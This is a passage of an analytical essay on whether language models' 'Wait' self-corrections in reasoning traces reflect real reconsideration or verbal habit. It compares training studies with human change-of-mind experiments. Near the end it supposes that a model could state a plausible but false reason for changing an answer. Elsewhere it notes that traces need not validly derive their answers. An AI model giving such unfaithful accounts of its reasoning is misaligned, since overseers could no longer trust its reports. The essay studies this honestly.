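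Countdown also makes selective revision unusually easy, because a wrong total visibly differs from the target. Later in training, Qwen used fewer cue words and stopped commenting on its failed attempts. It just tried one combination after another until it found one that worked.

Kou and colleagues tested selectivity more directly. They took correct partial solutions, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. They ran this test on OLMo-3 before and after its developers trained it on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

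| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" with no error | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.27 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.48 |

This measures trigger sensitivity for the cue word itself, which most studies of revisions don't do. A model with only a blanket habit would score zero. Training made OLMo-3 write "wait" more readily whether or not the text contained an error, but the increase after errors was much larger. The result is hard to explain as mere habit, even though Kou and colleagues tested only arithmetic errors and had no control for harmless oddities in the text. It also doesn't show that the model located the error.

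The same model also shows signs of habit. Its overall rate of "wait" rose about two and a half times, partly through repetitions such as "wait, wait". The rise was largest on primary-school problems, from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.03 to 7.37 on the 2024 AIME. Models make fewer mistakes on easy problems, so error detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

Outcome rewards don't always make a model write "wait" more often. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces containing sentences that began with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write "wait" once in about three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also almost disappeared when they allowed much longer responses, so the length limit wasn't the cause.

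How training changes a model's use of "wait" evidently depends on the details of the method, as well as on whether the word is useful or decorative. The same training method slightly lowered OLMo-3's rate of "wait", while the method its developers used multiplied it.

Kou and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about studies that use a language model to label revisions. In a sample of sentences from OLMo-3, human experts found that the share containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training, whereas one language model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label behaviours, so their accuracy results are more reliable than their counts of backtracking.

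### Revisions with nothing to revise

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, then repeated the training with damaged traces. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
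| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All cue words removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. Their results support that ranking, but they overstate it when they say damaged content has "minimal impact". Training on correct traces raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Traces with wrong answers gave about two-thirds of that gain, and traces in which 70% of the digits were random gave a bit over half.

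Random digits turn a line like "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68" into nonsense, so the model can't have learned its arithmetic from such lines. It probably already knew how to correct mistakes and learned from the traces to go back over its work. A model trained on traces without cue words still did well, which supports the same explanation.

Training on shuffled traces produced something much closer to a pure habit of speech, evidently teaching the model to announce revisions without teaching it to revise. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The model also referred to earlier calculations and cases that didn't exist. It used more cue words than the model trained on properly ordered traces, but was no more accurate than the original model.

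A different kind of damage did much less harm in Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included traces from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the square with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to square n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number left. Because each line of an A* trace follows fixed rules, a program can check whether a model's trace is valid. No such check exists for ordinary reasoning in words.

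Models trained on correct traces often found a correct path after writing an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between problems, so that each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's trace. Models trained on these did about as well as those trained on correct traces on familiar kinds of maze, and better on unfamiliar kinds. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate but didn't consistently make their traces more valid.

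This result need not conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that steps from other problems ruin training. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped whole traces, which remained internally coherent, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from different problems within one trace. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the tokens mean. The maze models may also have learned to find the path without relying on the trace.

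The maze study is good evidence that a trace can look like reasoning and accompany a right answer without being a valid derivation of it. It is weaker evidence about corrections in words, such as "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68", because the models were small, had no prior knowledge of language, and wrote search records.

### A direction the base model already had

Fine-tuning may teach a model to respond in a new way to information that it already represented. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found signs of this in Llama 3.1-8B and the R1 distillate built from it. They ran the distillate's traces through the base model and calculated

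v = average activations shortly before backtracking − average activations overall

The positions that worked best were about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. The distillate backtracked more when Ward and colleagues added v to its activations, but the same change had no such effect on the base model. Apparently, the base model already had the representation, and the distillate had learned to use it as one of the inputs to backtracking.

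The direction didn't work simply by making the word "wait" more likely. Ward and colleagues think it represents something more abstract, but they don't know what. It was active in much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Random noise also made the distillate write "wait" more often, which fits the worry that any disturbance might set off a revision. These results come from one pair of models and may not hold for others.

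*From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained model rarely wrote reflections, but its activations still differed clearly between contexts with and without reflection.

These findings make it less plausible that "Wait" is just a verbal tic copied from other models' traces. But a habit can also depend on internal signals, as eating when bored does. We would need to know whether the signal in the distilled model tracks mistakes.

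### Drilled habits and trained intelligence

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued that people acquire habits by drill and intelligent capacities by training. A recruit drills with a rifle until he can perform the movements without attending to them, and each performance is a copy of the last. Training may also be repetitive, but it includes criticism and example and develops the pupil's own judgement. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind watches each step, adjusts to what she finds, and is ready for something to go wrong.

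Outcome rewards look more like drill, since the model makes a huge number of attempts and is scored on each without criticism of individual steps. But Ryle's contrast also concerns how people perform afterwards. The model trained on shuffled traces opened with "Wait" almost regardless of circumstances, so it had a habit in Ryle's sense. OLMo-3's "wait" is less clearly a habit, because it followed about three-quarters of the planted errors but also a quarter of the correct passages.

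Ryle also thought that people who act intelligently are still learning as they act. A model's weights stay fixed while it writes a trace, so it can learn only in the limited sense that its later steps depend on its earlier ones. A model would meet Ryle's condition to some extent if it stopped using a method that had failed twice, but not if it kept returning to that method.

Even a thoroughly drilled habit can be rational. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, defines habitual actions as ones that people repeat, control, and perform automatically, meaning without deliberating or trying. He objects to the common view, which he traces to Davidson, that rational actions are the same as actions done for reasons. He argues that people often act rationally out of habit without acting for a reason. For example, he reaches for his keys on their usual hook without thinking, which leaves him free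 to think about the day ahead.

Pollard argues that an action can be rational without being done for a reason. If so, a model's routine "Wait" could be a sensible thing to write even when nothing in particular prompted it, much as Bratman's habits of reconsideration can be reasonable. The fact that it is sensible therefore doesn't support the claim that the model noticed a mistake.

Pollard's condition of control is harder to meet. A knee reflex happens whether or not the person wants it to, but someone who habitually drives on the left can switch to the right in Calais, and is to blame if they don't. To test for similar control in a model, an experimenter could state in the question that a calculator has already confirmed 17 × 24 = 408. If the model rechecked 408 just as often as it did without that statement, its rechecking would look more like a reflex than a habit in Pollard's sense.

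### Whether an origin in reward rules out reasons

Even if a model writes "Wait" because such text led to reward in training, it can also write it because 58 is wrong. Reward may explain why the model tends to write "Wait" after certain kinds of text, while the slip explains why it did so on this occasion.

People learn to reason in a partly similar way. Children learn arithmetic from teachers who praise right answers and mark wrong ones, and some of them check their sums only because checking has earned them better grades. If learning through reward prevented people from acting for reasons, none of these children could correct a sum because it was wrong. The bookkeeper might have started her Friday check to please an employer, but she still changed the 5 to a 6 because she had misread the figure.

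The comparison is imperfect because a teacher can explain what is wrong with a faulty line, while an outcome reward gives the same credit or blame to every token in the attempt. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* argues that we therefore have little reason to expect this kind of training to make traces more valid. The maze results support this, but OLMo-3's "wait" became more sensitive to errors under an outcome reward.

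These results may differ because the reward depends only on the final answer. If the model uses its trace to reach the answer, catching mistakes will earn it more reward, and training can strengthen whatever helped it catch them. If the model reaches the answer some other way, a nonsensical trace gets the same reward as a valid one. The same kind of reward could therefore produce revisions that respond to reasons in one model and empty revisions in another, so we can't tell which kind a revision is just from knowing that it came from reward.

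The origin does help to predict where revisions will fail:

- Suppose the model writes 350 + 58 = 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel out and the answer is right. An outcome reward gives no reason to correct either product, so a model trained on it should miss such pairs more often than single slips that spoil the answer.
- A model may react to signs that usually accompanied errors in training, and so wrongly "correct" the £58 in the ticket problem with the discount.
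- A habit learned with one format may not appear in another. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that Kou and colleagues presented with worked examples, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens even after reinforcement learning.

The first two predictions are untested, and the third example concerns how often a word appears, not how well the model corrects errors. Failures like these would show that the sensitivity has a narrow range, but it could still be present in familiar cases, just as Pollard can reach for an empty hook and still know where he usually keeps his keys.

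### Self-correction as a figure of speech

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compares models' self-corrections to epanorthosis, a device from classical rhetoric in which speakers go back over what they have just said to strengthen it, soften it or take it back. Cicero, for instance, says that his enemy Catiline is alive, then corrects himself by adding that Catiline even comes into the Senate.

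Boggia mostly discusses a promotional style of writing, as in "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change." He found that three Claude models used this construction about twice as often as human writers in speeches, and about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. He cautions that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. A one-line instruction to avoid the construction reduced its use by 72% in Italian speeches.

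He then extends the comparison to reasoning traces, which he didn't measure. He thinks a model has no module that fires on "wait" and no representation of changing its mind. But words like that change the probabilities of what comes next, so textual self-correction can work "even without a mind behind it". He adds that models can't reliably correct themselves unless the correction is grounded in something concrete, such as a tool's result or a retrieved fact.

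Some experiments support him. In Tsui's study, adding "Wait" to a wrong answer led models to correct errors they had otherwise left alone, so the word can help even if nothing in the model prompted it. But if the rhetorical form accounted for most of the benefit, models trained on more of it should do better, and models trained without it should do worse. Li and colleagues' shuffled traces taught a model to use plenty of cue words without improving its accuracy, while traces without any cue words produced most of the usual gain. The steps that follow "Wait" seem to matter more than the word, and they have to connect with the steps before it.

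His claim about the inside of the model is also too confident. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that appears before backtracking and can cause it. The direction may not represent a change of mind, but backtracking does have identifiable internal causes. OLMo-3 is also more likely to write "wait" after errors, which is hard to explain if the word is only decorative.

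Boggia's history offers a more useful comparison in the orators Quintilian described, who pretended to regret or reconsider what they had just said because it made them seem spontaneous and less calculating. They knew the correction before they made the statement. A model that had settled on 408 before it wrote 398 would be in a similar position.

The second sentence of "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" does not correct a mistake in the first. The rhetorical view may therefore fit needless rechecks well. It fits actual corrections less well, because a model that changes a product from 58 to 68 has replaced a wrong answer with the right one, however it phrases the change.

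Boggia doesn't settle whether a model's self-corrections need a mind behind them to be genuine. He presents both John Searle's view that symbols alone don't amount to understanding and the functionalist reply that effects are what matter. Whichever view is right, Boggia's description of an empty form would fit a model that announced an error in 17 × 4 when the error was in 17 × 20.

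## How people's changes of mind compare

It would be unfair to judge language models by tests that people regularly fail. The best-known experiments on human changes of mind show when people abandon a first answer, how often the new one is better, and how well people can explain what they did. They can't provide human scores for all four tests because they didn't use matched texts that differ in a single error.

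### Changing direction in mid-movement

Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, had three people watch a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drifted left or right. The participants judged the direction and moved a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so the participants could learn nothing more by looking. Each person completed 1,500 test trials. In some of them, the hand started towards one target, then curved to the other.

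Most of these reversals corrected a mistake, and they made all three people more accurate. Someone who judged the dots afresh with the same accuracy would not improve, because they would lose as many right answers as they gained, like the invented model that retries at random.

The extra accuracy came from evidence that had arrived too late to affect the first choice. The brain needs time to process what the eyes take in and to start the hand moving. Resulaj and colleagues estimated that these delays add up to 300 to 400 milliseconds, so dots shown in the last few hundred milliseconds before the hand moved had almost no effect on the first choice. On their account, the brain keeps processing this evidence and sometimes reverses the choice.

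They model the decision as a noisy running total, which rises with evidence of rightward motion and falls with evidence of leftward motion. The person chooses right when the total reaches a bound B and left when it reaches −B. Without any bias towards one side, the chance that the first choice is correct is

P(first choice correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μB))

where μ is the average strength of the evidence for the true direction. A higher bound makes first choices slower but more accurate. The total keeps changing after the choice, and a person who chose right switches to left if, before a deadline,

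running total ≤ B − Δ

For all three people, the best-fitting Δ lay between B and 2B. With invented values of 10 for B and 15 for Δ, a person who chose the right-hand option at +10 would reverse only if the total fell to −5, so they would keep their choice even if the evidence tipped slightly the other way. A rule that always followed the balance of the evidence predicted more reversals than people made. Bratman would expect something like this, since changing course takes effort and a slight advantage may not justify that effort.

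On this model, a person changes their mind when a running total of evidence crosses one threshold and then a second. The person needs no words, doesn't have to notice a mistake, and doesn't go back over old evidence. Random fluctuations early in the display tended to favour the first choice, while on trials with a reversal, those just before the movement tended to favour the final one. Resulaj and colleagues take this as evidence that people were not reconsidering what they had already seen.

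The reversals therefore respond to reasons, but it is less clear that they are reconsiderations. They are if reaching the bound settled the question, because late evidence then reopened it. But Smith, who explains the stability of intentions by the order in which a system does its tasks, could reply that the hand started moving before the person had finished thinking.

The result seems to generalise to similar tasks. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* describes four more people whose reversals also tended to improve accuracy. But with only two targets, someone who abandons one can only go to the other, so these experiments can't test content sensitivity. In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012) tested 14 people with two and with four possible directions. Changes of mind improved final performance in both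 versions.

A model working on 17 × 24 has the whole question from the start, so it has no late evidence of this kind. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) may offer a closer parallel in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*. They found that people also reversed their choices when they got no new evidence after the first decision, mostly when the first response was slow, and they suggest that a distinct mechanism is responsible. Resulaj and colleagues accept that their model would need additions to explain changes that depend on memory or on new values. They speculate that one neural mechanism explains both corrected movements and changes of mind about propositions, but didn't test this.

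### Second thoughts in exams

Students who change exam answers are more like a model revising an intermediate answer, because the question stays the same. Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller studied such students in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005). According to a later account of the research by Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, coders found 3,291 changed answers in the multiple-choice psychology exams of 1,561 students. Of these changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another.

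Students corrected two answers for every one they spoiled, but that ratio doesn't prove they knew which answers to change. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's smallest model had a similar ratio when forced to attempt maths problems again, even though it wasn't selective, because most of its first answers were wrong.

To judge how selectively the students changed their answers, we would need to know how many of their first answers were right. Of the changes, 74% replaced a wrong answer and 25% replaced a right one. If half of all first answers were right, students were about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If three-quarters were right, they were about nine times as likely. They would have been unselective only if about three-quarters of their first answers were wrong, the rate expected from guessing among four options. So the students were almost certainly more likely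 to change an answer when it was wrong, as trigger sensitivity requires.

When students gave up a wrong answer, they switched to the right one 69% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random from the other three options.

The exams also help interpret the finding that model traces with a shift are less often right. Only 51% of the students' changed answers ended up right. If students did better on the rest of the exam, as seems likely, then they too were less often right when they changed an answer, even though changing answers raised their scores.

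The comparison is limited because the students chose which questions to revisit, while D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro imposed the second attempts on their model. The coders could also see that a student had changed an answer but not why. The student might have recalled a fact, noticed a misreading or found a hint in a later question. Nor could the coders see which questions a student had reconsidered without changing the answer.

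In a later study, described in The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, students marked each answer in a real exam as a "guess" or "known" and noted whether they had revised it. Most revised answers were correct, and on the questions that caused the most uncertainty, students who kept their first answer were wrong more than half the time. Their own sense of uncertainty could therefore have helped them decide which answers to reconsider.

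Yet about three in four students expect changing answers to lower their score, according to Wirtz and colleagues. In a survey at Texas A&M University, 55% of teachers agreed and only 16% thought it would help. In a review of 33 studies, none found that changing answers had left test takers worse off.

Wirtz and colleagues explain the belief by regret. Giving up a right answer feels worse than failing to correct a wrong one, so people remember it better. To test this, they showed people a mock game show contestant who either always stuck with a first instinct or always switched. The two strategies produced equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but people remembered sticking as more helpful. Evidently, people can be good at revising their answers while being wrong about whether revising works.

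### Reasons for choices people didn't make

People can also be wrong about what they chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they then handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

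After excluding two people who had seen through the trick, the researchers had 354 trials in which the faces were switched. People noticed 46 of the switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers also counted everything that came out in interviews afterwards. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who had missed every switch, 84% said they would notice if someone did this to them. The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*.

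People explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had. Some of their reasons fitted only the face they had rejected, such as liking her dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Other reasons fitted only their original choice, such as liking her smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn face.

The switch resembles a planted error because the experimenter substitutes an answer and the person carries on as if it were theirs. People had an advantage over a model because they could remember the face they had pointed to. But there was no fact about which face was more attractive, so the substituted choice wasn't wrong in the way that 58 is the wrong product. People also had no reason to expect a trick, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most would have spotted the switches if asked to look for them. Carelessness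 doesn't fully explain the effect, since *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss the changes when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues present choice blindness as a way to continue the work of Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On their account, people asked why they did something work out a plausible cause from general ideas about what influences people. They may get it right, but only because the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

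PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts the article's best-known study, in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings that were secretly identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to. Their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that it had changed. Jia and Mu's silent bypass looks similar from the outside, since a model gets past an error without mentioning it.

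*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't show introspection on decisions to be untrustworthy, because it confuses the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had influenced her. This objection doesn't resolve the main difficulty for revisions, because "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68" looks like a statement of what caused the answer to change, and people seem to misreport causes.

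### When a model can see its first answer

In *Is Reflective Reasoning Supposed To Change Your Mind?*, Byrd gives the example of someone who says that 121 × 17 is 2040, hears "Try again", finds the error and answers 2057. Both the answer and the reasons for it have changed, but Byrd thinks a change of reasons alone would count as a change of mind. By that definition, R1 could have changed its mind about the bolts of fiber while its answer stayed at 3. However, "Try again" also suggests that the first answer was wrong, because people seldom say it after a right answer.

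Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, controlled this kind of information. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. In a second turn, they gave it advice from an invented model, which they described as right between 50% and 100% of the time. The advice matched Gemma's first answer, opposed it or was concealed. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Researchers can't run an experiment like this on people, because people remember what they said.

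| How often Gemma changed its first answer | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice, with the first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Gemma was much less likely to switch answers when its own answer was visible, but this effect disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. This fits Tsui's finding that models often miss errors in their own responses that they correct in a user's message.

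Gemma changed wrong answers far more often than right ones, so it wasn't merely copying what it saw. Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its right answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was right. The difference, about 0.66, is a high trigger sensitivity, though the question was trivial. Gemma also kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, averaged over all kinds of advice.

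Gemma's confidence was less reasonable. When its own answer was visible and the adviser's was hidden, Gemma had no new information, yet it was on average about 21 percentage points more confident than an ideal reasoner would have been. When both answers were hidden, the average difference was almost zero. The martingale property rules out such a predictable rise.

Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

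(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

and it should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have on average. In this example, that would take it down to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect, at 1.095 times the ideal. Gemma even followed useless advice. On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin, but Gemma switched more often than not after such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

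People are also biased towards their earlier choices. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which people first made a two-way choice about the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the choice they had already made.

These revisions happened between turns of a conversation, not within a trace. Gemma answered with a single letter, so it had no written working to re-examine, and the challenge came from outside. In a trace, the first answer, 398, always stays visible, so a model might well be reluctant to give it up. But an experiment without working can't show whether the model would still be reluctant after rereading a line that wrongly gives 17 × 4 as 58.

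### Whether human failures lower the standard

People misreport the causes of their choices, defend choices they never made and favour an answer because it is their own. We still say they change their minds. One might conclude that we should hold models to no higher standard, and that an unreliable "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68" shouldn't count against them.

A standard that required people to know what had changed their minds would exclude the students in Bem and McConnell's experiment, and one that required any explanation at all would exclude the reversals in the dots experiment. Trigger sensitivity and content sensitivity concern what a revision depends on, and neither requires an accurate explanation. The people in the dots experiment and the exams did fairly well by that measure.

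Human failures don't lower the standard for that dependence. Someone who praises the wrong photograph has missed a switch and hasn't reconsidered which face she prefers. Her mistake doesn't make a model's similar mistake a success. If the bookkeeper overlooks a misread figure one Friday, we conclude that she failed to correct it that week, and our standard for correcting figures stays the same.

If anything, the experiments on people give us less reason to trust a model's explanations. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people build their explanations from common ideas about what causes what. A model can learn those ideas from text, so it could give the faulty product as its reason for changing 398 to 408 even if something else caused the change.

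A trace does have one advantage over the shoppers' explanations, which came after the choice and so couldn't have influenced it. A model writes "17 × 4 is 68" before it writes 408, so the sentence can help produce the new answer even if it misrepresents what prompted the "Wait".

A fair comparison would give people and models the same calculations with errors inserted, then record which steps they corrected and how often they changed a line that was already right. People would miss some of the errors. If a model did as well as people across as many kinds of error, anyone who said that only the people had reconsidered would need a reason other than performance, such as the view that models have no beliefs to revise.
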